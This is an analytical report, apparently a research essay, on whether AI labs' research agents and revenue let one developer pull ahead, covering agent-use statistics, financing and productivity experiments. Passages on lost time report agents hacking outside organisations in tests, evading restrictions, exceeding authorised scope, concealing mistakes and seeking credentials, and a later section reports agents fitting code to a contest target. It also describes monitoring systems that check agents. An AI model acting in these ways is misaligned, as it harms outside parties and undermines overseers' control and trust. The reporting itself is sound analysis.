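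A larger fleet is also more likely to have a serious crash. At Waymo's rate of three serious crashes in 271 million miles, a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would have one about every five months, even though Waymo's cars are far safer than human drivers. Regulators have treated some failures differently from Cruise's. Zoox paused driverless operations after a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025, updated the software in 270 vehicles and resumed service. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some had passed stopped school buses, but fixed the fault with a software update and kept operating. By October 2026, NHTSA was examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis had broken speed limits near schools, though none of those incidents involved a collision or an injury.

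## AI developers' own records: research agents and the lead between laboratories

Unlike robotaxi companies, which must report their crashes to a regulator, AI developers have no comparable duty to report how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what companies should report, so most of the evidence consists of figures that developers chose to publish. Those figures matter because a developer whose agents help build better agents could widen its lead without first winning customers or revenue.

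### What research agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. In January 2026, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code. By August they did more of every kind of work, especially technical troubleshooting and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their work. One support team stopped holding help sessions for researchers after attendance fell.

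OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. These figures measure running time, so they count hours spent on a mistaken approach the same as hours spent on a successful one.

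At Google, agents in some parts of the research process test hypotheses, train trial models and evaluate the results, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026). They directly control part of the computing capacity reserved for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and Google plans to increase that share.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks about one action in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Staff also supervise the agents they start, but the monitoring systems themselves require very little human attention.

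People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind its newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers working on safety, or on training after the first phase, credited people with all of them, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those working on the first phase had developed some ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

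### What the companies count

Three companies have published figures on how much research work AI does with little human help. OpenAI's figures come from a November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Google's come from its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, summarised in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

| Company | Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
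|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI | Two- to four-hour research tasks that agents finish unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI | Four- to eight-hour research tasks that agents finish unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that staff delegate entirely to an agent | 7.5% (April) | 11.9% (September) |

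These percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because each measures something different. Anthropic uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

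To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level. If both models tend to overrate Claude's contribution, the index is too high. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent may also exaggerate how much Claude improved, since many tasks could have been just below AL4 and reached that level after a small improvement.

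Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it would not mean a large gain in speed. If it were a share of working time and Claude's part took no time, the other 74 percent would still take as long as before, so research would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining tasks would raise that figure, while the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it. Code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can check it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

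The success rates OpenAI reports depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded unaided in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent that involved launching one, and 25 percent that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Staff also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if staff learned to avoid delegating what agents do badly, and it would understate the improvement if staff started to delegate harder work. In the September analysis, which also counts tasks completed with help as successes, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

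The share of OpenAI's research computing used by coding agents has grown 100-fold, much faster than the agents' success rates. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical research employee's output has risen 124-fold since December, apparently meaning the output of that employee's agents. Increases this large are possible only from a very low starting point. The agents' share of computing must have started at 1 percent or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again.

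### Whether research has become faster

Google has published the most detailed evidence against a large acceleration. Its safety report found no significant end-to-end speed-up in AI research, even though AI wrote more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code. Google combines the results of 92 tests into an index of Gemini's progress. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, a 30 percent increase that is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributes to more investment and computing capacity. The report also relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, so it could have missed a moderate speed-up.

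Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's contribution to its own development was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The effect may have grown in the meantime, but Mathur gives no figures to support Kavukcuoglu's claim, and Google had a commercial reason to make it, so the October report is better evidence.

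Anthropic's system card of September 2026, a safety report that accompanies a new model, found no sustained twofold acceleration. Research could be 50 percent faster without reaching that threshold. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Its engineers reported a fourfold gain, which implies that doubling progress would require a gain of about 40-fold.

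*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes this estimate. Redwood guesses that the pace of progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If so, a true fourfold gain should already have nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. Either the engineers overestimated their gain, or making them faster helps research less than Redwood thinks.

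In a survey described in its November update, OpenAI asked 101 research employees what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is also an opinion, but it is much lower than the fourfold gain at Anthropic.

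Staff opinion has mattered so much partly because the tests have become too easy. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* that Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of its models' research ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Harder tests still expose weaknesses. For example, Argon solves only about half the tasks in one of Google DeepMind's internal tests.

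The November figures show that the success rate on OpenAI's real research tasks lasting two to four hours doubled in seven months. A change in the tasks could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. This makes it harder to believe the technology writer Ramez Naam's argument, made in September 2026, that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat.

Better performance on research tasks has not clearly led to faster progress in the models themselves. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. That was more than two years before most OpenAI researchers were using agents in their daily work. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in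 which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

OpenAI's own version of the ECI shows the best models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small and may come from the different methods and periods. But the full effect of agents would not be visible yet, because they became common only in the summer of 2026 and a research result can take months to reach a finished model.

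OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of running the company's models by 20 percent, so the same budget could support 25 percent more use. OpenAI claims that such gains compound, but a single saving raises capacity only once. It would compound only if the extra capacity led to further savings that did not keep getting smaller.

### Whether the heaviest users are pulling away

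The November update says that the heaviest users of agents within OpenAI are pulling further ahead, as measured by the cost of their agents at public prices. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile used about $23,000 worth of agents a day, 9.6 times the median of $2,400. The ratio had fallen from about 12 in mid-August to about 7.5 in September before rising again. Spending also doesn't show who produced better research, since some people have work that suits agents, such as monitoring many training runs at once.

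Epoch AI's record of the top ECI score is better evidence about the gap between companies because it applies one measure to every developer. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. If one developer's lead had been compounding throughout, that developer should have stayed on top for longer each time, until the lead stopped changing hands. Competition has remained close since then. Google released four new Gemini models in the autumn of 2026 and, according to the Financial Times, regained its standing among the leaders.

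Some of the 17 changes may be measurement error. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans almost six months of progress at 14 points a year.

The leading models are also close on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's best model 1,503 points in March 2026, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that people would prefer its model's answer about 53 percent of the time. But models that answer ordinary questions almost equally well can still differ greatly in how well they do research.

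### What public scores leave out

A developer can stay ahead in private while the public lead keeps changing. Suppose two laboratories both improve by 14 ECI points a year, and Laboratory A is always one month ahead of Laboratory B. Each releases its best model every four months, with B's releases falling halfway between A's. B releases its model two months after A's last release, which more than makes up for its one-month lag, so B takes the public lead even though A has a better model internally. Two months later, A takes the lead back. The public lead would change six times a year for as long as A's private lead stayed below two months.

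The hidden gap can be larger if A waits longer than B to release its models. If A holds each finished model for three months and B for one, the public lead keeps changing until A's private lead reaches four months. Frequent changes in the public lead therefore can't rule out a private lead of a few months, but they are good evidence against one of a year or more, unless a developer holds models back for about that long.

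Government decisions can also delay the release of a finished model. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that, in June 2026, an American export-control directive kept Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public, and OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners". OpenAI expected wider access within weeks and argued that such a process should not become normal. A developer that can use a model internally during the delay has a research tool that its rivals can't buy.

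OpenAI's spending may be a sign of this. The median researcher's use of agents was steady at about $150 to $165 a day in early summer, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the rise began when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release only in September. The timing fits, but OpenAI tightened its restrictions on Astra on 7 August while spending was still rising, so something else may have contributed.

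Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to models, combined with large budgets for running them, could widen a laboratory's lead. The value of early access depends on how much the model speeds up research and how long rivals take to match it. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than rivals' best model does, and rivals match it after six weeks, the developer gains 1.2 weeks of progress. Repeating this with every new model could give the developer a constant yearly edge, s in the gap equation. The gain would raise k only if a larger lead also brought longer exclusive access or a bigger increase in speed. If rivals have equally good unreleased models, the advantages cancel out.

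Internal scores can mislead too. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* examines a large jump by Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It suggests that the jump may be temporary if it came from an unusually large model, and that Anthropic may optimise more for the tests it uses internally. Naam found a smaller jump when he adjusted the scores to match public ones, though his analysis may contain errors, according to the post.

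### Time lost after agents broke the rules

Agents can also reduce a developer's lead. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of lost progress is only about half a point, but two weeks is more than a quarter of the time that the median leader stayed at the top. If its rival kept going, a laboratory one month ahead would lose half its lead in a two-week pause and all of it in a one-month pause.

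The real loss may have been smaller, because OpenAI could use its computing capacity for something else. On 7 August, it restricted Astra further because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59 percent. Computing for other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction. OpenAI's best model was delayed, but most of the machines were still used for research.

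Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, after its own models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies lost time, so the gap between them probably changed less than either company's progress did. A developer that kept training could have gained on both. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, so it wants any slowdown to include several laboratories in several countries.

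OpenAI had to stop again in September, when it paused training and much other work with its most capable models after an agent evaded its restrictions. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The work on that model was probably not all wasted, since OpenAI went on to develop GPT-6.2 Astra. Its researchers used more agents in October than in September, so the pause did not stop most internal use for long.

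Less serious failures also take up time. Scripps News reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months, such as models concealing mistakes or seeking credentials without permission. The staff time OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved from other work. Moving them may prevent longer interruptions later, but it leaves fewer people to improve the models in the meantime.

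Monitoring AI agents requires computing power for as long as they run. For OpenAI's riskiest work, it can use about 20 percent as much as the agents themselves, according to *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power would then run about 17 percent fewer agents. If more autonomy made each agent 20 percent more productive but required this monitoring, the laboratory would get no more research from the same computing power, although it would still save its researchers' time.

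## Revenue and computing capacity: does income finance a wider lead

In the reinvestment loop, better agents bring in revenue, which pays for computing capacity. The developer uses that capacity to train better agents and to let customers use more of them. If the loop is strong, the company that earns the most should pull away from the others. Company accounts show that customers pay for better agents and that companies spend the money on capacity. We still largely have to assume how far extra capacity puts one company's models ahead of another's.

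### The smaller company overtook the larger one

AI developers often describe their sales by a run rate, the revenue they would earn in a year at the current pace. Anthropic's was about $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion a year later and $47 billion in late May 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. These are the latest figures:

| Company | Run rate | Date | Origin of the figure |
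|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $71 billion | 30 September 2026 | Company filing |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 31 October 2026 | Company filing |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion | September 2026 | Press accounts of what OpenAI told investors |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion | End of November 2026 | Unnamed sources |

The Anthropic figures, reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, come from the documents for its initial public offering (IPO), where a false number could lead to lawsuits. OpenAI's figures are less certain. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) gave nearly $70 billion in late September, citing unnamed sources. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that the figure later came down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the run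 rate had not grown by the end of November and was about 20 percent below OpenAI's internal forecast.

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Anthropic overtook it within about a year, with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 compared with about $10 billion for OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the OpenAI figure to an unnamed source. This reversal suggests that higher income does not reliably finance a wider lead.

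Accounting differences explain only part of the new revenue gap. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). In the first half of 2026, partner fees and marketing took about 19% of Anthropic's revenue, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Subtracting the same share from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue leaves $13.8 billion, still about 1.4 times OpenAI's.

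Since Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue, its lead has not widened steadily. Its revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's in both the second and third quarters. The ratio of their run rates was about 1.4 at the end of September and rose to about 1.6 in October, when Anthropic's run rate grew by $10 billion and OpenAI's did not change.

### From better agents to revenue

Sales have changed within months of new product releases. At the start of the third quarter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said annualized revenue grew 70 percent that quarter and doubled among business customers. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the later stall on a disappointing launch of GPT-6.2.

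Anthropic's growth followed a similar pattern. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the company's slower summer growth partly to models that customers disliked. He expected Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, to restore growth, and the October figure fits that prediction. But both companies also cut prices during these months, so better models may not explain all of the growth.

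Anthropic overtook OpenAI partly because of its coding tool, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Business customers provide about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue and more than half of OpenAI's, but these shares cover much more than coding agents. Anthropic's existing customers also increased their spending quickly. By September 2026, a group that had spent $100 a year earlier was spending roughly $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

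Anthropic's customers can leave as quickly as they came. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many have no long-term contract, and that five customers supplied about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of Anthropic's sales may also help rivals catch up. The company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of that revenue came from customers who broke its terms. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), these customers probably include other laboratories training models on Claude's answers.

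### Who pays for the machines

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors had to cover the difference. In the first half of 2026, that share fell to 55 percent. By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent about $9.4 billion more than it took in from customers and other income. Its operations generated $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra.

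OpenAI still depends on investors. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. However, OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for about three years at that pace. Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, but the two companies had about the same amount of money available.

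Outside funding weakens the link between income and capacity. Suppose the leader earns $17 billion a quarter and the follower earns $10 billion. If both spend everything on computing, the leader can buy 1.7 times as much. If investors give each company another $20 billion that quarter, the leader has $37 billion and the follower has $30 billion, so the leader can buy only 1.23 times as much. Similarly, in the RAND model, reinvestment widens a lead only if it outweighs the forces that close the hardware gap.

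OpenAI has committed to spend more on computing than Anthropic over the next few years. 박 reports that OpenAI's commitments come to about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Anthropic's filing lists a total of $900.9 billion, but only about $451.6 billion of that falls before the end of 2030. The two companies may define a commitment differently, and neither has received most of the capacity yet. These plans depend much more on what the companies expect to earn, and on what investors will believe, than on current revenue.

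Investors can also widen a lead by favouring the company that is ahead. In November, Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares to suppliers and other partners raised $26 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). The company received about $105 billion of this before fees, more than three times its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

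ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026) reports that OpenAI was meanwhile struggling to raise $20 billion, after first seeking $30 billion. It was approaching many of the same investors as Anthropic, and one of them called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO. If this continues, investors who for years helped a follower catch up will instead strengthen the reinvestment loop.

Debt has paid for much less. Anthropic owed $6.2 billion at the end of September, though it may issue up to $42 billion in notes to the chip company Broadcom. Its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. OpenAI has no credit rating, which could make borrowing more expensive.

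Cloud companies pay for some of the capacity by investing in their customers. Amazon and Google together own 28.4 percent of Anthropic and sell it computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Amazon committed another $25 billion of equity and Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Some of Amazon's money will return to it as sales. Anthropic gets capacity sooner than its own income would allow, but it also takes on bills that it must pay even if its customers leave.

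### What more capacity produces

Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic reports that demand exceeds its computing capacity, so it can use extra capacity to serve more customers and bring in revenue almost at once.

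These gains have recently become more expensive. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, revenue rose by about $6.9 billion and computing costs by about $2.2 billion, or $3.10 of new revenue for each extra dollar of computing costs. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by about $5.4 billion and computing costs by about $4.3 billion, or $1.25 for each extra dollar. That ratio may improve over time, because the added costs include research that has yet to reach customers and capacity that Anthropic bought at high short-term prices.

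The effect of capacity on the models themselves is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues' figure is 4.5 ECI points per doubling of training capacity. If models improve by 14 points a year, a developer with twice its rival's capacity would be about four months ahead, other things being equal. A 1.7-fold advantage would give a lead of about three months, and the 1.23-fold advantage that remains when investors fund both companies would give about five weeks. To double a three-month lead, the leader would need 2.9 times its rival's capacity instead of 1.7 times.

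Rivals also have to spend more each year to keep up. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A rival would have had to increase its spending about fivefold to keep the same ratio to Anthropic's. Anthropic could afford the increase because its revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, but growth that fast is unlikely to last.

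The loop is slow as well. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, so a large part of the capacity it orders with income from late 2026 may not be running until 2028. By then, the leader on Epoch AI's index could have changed many times. OpenAI's higher revenue in 2025 did not stop Anthropic from overtaking it, but given this delay, that revenue may have helped pay for the models with which OpenAI recovered in the summer of 2026.

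Thezvi describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning automating research. If this worked, each dollar of computing would improve the models more than it has so far, and the estimates of three months and five weeks would be too low.

### Falling prices and fixed bills

Income grows only if customers buy enough extra work to more than offset the fall in its price. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, so customers must buy about 1.67 times as many tasks for revenue to stay the same. The company kept its margins because the new model was also more efficient to run. A follower with a less efficient model would lose money by matching that price.

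Price cuts can also help a follower. The Straits Times lists them among the reasons OpenAI regained momentum, and in October OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. Customers can also run open models, which anyone can download. Pinterest told investors that open models trained on its own data had cut the cost of some operations by more than 92 percent. The leader cannot charge much for a better model when a cheap one meets the customer's needs.

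*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasises that falling prices are dangerous for a company with fixed bills. Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 total $70.7 billion, or 87 percent of its October run rate. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Anthropic's coding tool and other products could be close to saturation. If sales stopped growing, paying for capacity that would otherwise extend its lead could force Anthropic to cut research.

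### Whether scarcity protects the leader

A shortage of chips, electricity or sites gives an advantage to whoever reserved supply first. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). These purchases were a main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). If short-term capacity cost 50 percent more, a company that had reserved early would get 1.5 times as much computing for the same budget. On the ECI estimate, that equals a little over two months of progress.

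Rivals can still get machines that another company reserved early, because the owner may prefer to rent them to a competitor. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, has agreed to supply Anthropic with capacity for up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running. Scarce machines can therefore move to the company with the most paying customers, even if another company secured them first. This favours high revenue over early planning and strengthens the reinvestment loop for a leader that can outbid its rivals.

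Money can also get round some limits on electricity supply, where a poorer developer would have to wait for the grid. In June 2026, the American energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. It has also reportedly agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

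Chips are harder to obtain this way, because new factories take years to build. The memory-chip maker Micron and the processor manufacturer TSMC both bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. They might favour Anthropic when supplies are short, but they also have good reason to keep several large customers.

A shortage of computing capacity can also narrow the gap between companies. When Anthropic cannot serve everyone who wants Claude, some customers will buy from a rival that has spare capacity, and their payments help that rival expand. But OpenAI has also called computing power a bottleneck, so it may not have any to spare. While both companies are short of capacity, each one's sales depend more on how many machines it has than on whose model is better, so a small lead in quality earns less than it would if capacity were plentiful.

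## Experiments on how far AI agents speed up research

A developer with limited computing capacity could still pull ahead if its agents got more research out of each machine. To test this, researchers would have to measure how a more capable model changes the whole research process, from choosing a question to judging the result, but most experiments have measured AI's effect on a single task.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) shows that the overall speed-up depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks hold up the work. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, two of them spent writing code. An agent that writes the code five times as fast cuts the project to 8.4 weeks, so research goes 19 percent faster. An agent that writes it ten times as fast cuts the project to 8.2 weeks, a further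 gain of only about 2 percent.

That 2 percent determines how much the better agent helps build its own successor. Cunningham and colleagues compare this kind of figure with their threshold of about 15 percent for each ECI point. Studies that compare AI with no AI cannot provide such a figure.

### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly choosing for each task whether the developer could use AI. Bowley (2026) recounts in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers were 19 percent slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. On average, they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

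The trial is poor evidence about AI agents in late 2026, because it tested much weaker tools on people who already knew their code well. But it shows that users can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR started a second trial later in 2025 but could not get reliable results. In an announcement quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR said that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI doubled the speed of four developers in ten and made no difference to the other six, a trial without those four would find no effect.

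METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. It could not reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once. Bowley points out that METR considered the data too compromised to support the 18 percent productivity gain that some readers took from the results. In February, METR (2026) proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people would accept working without AI. Recruitment will probably get harder as agents improve, since working without AI is a bigger sacrifice for people who gain more from it.

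### What people report about themselves

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to stop using AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The workers' median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but they reported that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

Speed can rise more than value because people do extra tasks once those tasks become easy. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one day instead of five, a fivefold gain in speed. But if she would otherwise have skipped the chart and lost little, the gain in value is small.

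Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The typical respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value in March 2025, around when METR's trial found a slowdown. However, the two studies covered different people and tasks.

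The fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff came from a poll of 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of how long their current tasks would take without AI. By that measure, the researcher's chart would count as a fivefold gain. Anthropic's employees also have a stake in the product they were rating.

Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless argues that AI has more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic. He applies standard economic assumptions to the company's report that staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. A gain of about twofold would roughly fit both his estimate and the upper end of METR's survey, though neither measured research output.

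### Agents working alone

Researchers can also test agents working without human help, which removes the need for a control group of reluctant developers. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude is asked to speed up code that trains a small language model. It made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In an alignment experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. They did better than people in a limited comparison.

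A program can score both tasks, which suits agents well. Cunningham and colleagues cite system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI in which recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. A 52-fold gain also requires starting code that is far from the best possible.

METR tested agents on code that people had been improving for almost two years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as they can on eight Nvidia chips. They cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. By then, AI agents had set four recent records, according to METR (2026).

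For its July study of the contest, METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. METR concluded that a further 1 percent improvement took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. It then let six models work alone from the contest's 78th record, set in March 2026, giving each up to five days and $10,000.

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than a person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. At METR's assumed wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR ran their code again.

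Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4 percent faster. Only 60 percent of Claude's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes the contest's maintainer would have accepted. Some of the rejected changes worked only because the agents had fitted them to the contest's exact target.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Claude's horizon would be $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for each 1 percent improvement, but only $120 if they needed $1,000. METR's setup was also inefficient, with experiments using 70 to 90 percent of most budgets. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have let the agents find a much larger improvement.

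*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, Claude had six days and up to $3,000 in model running costs to produce a paper. Open-ended research has no automatic score, so the researchers who wrote the original papers graded Claude's. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

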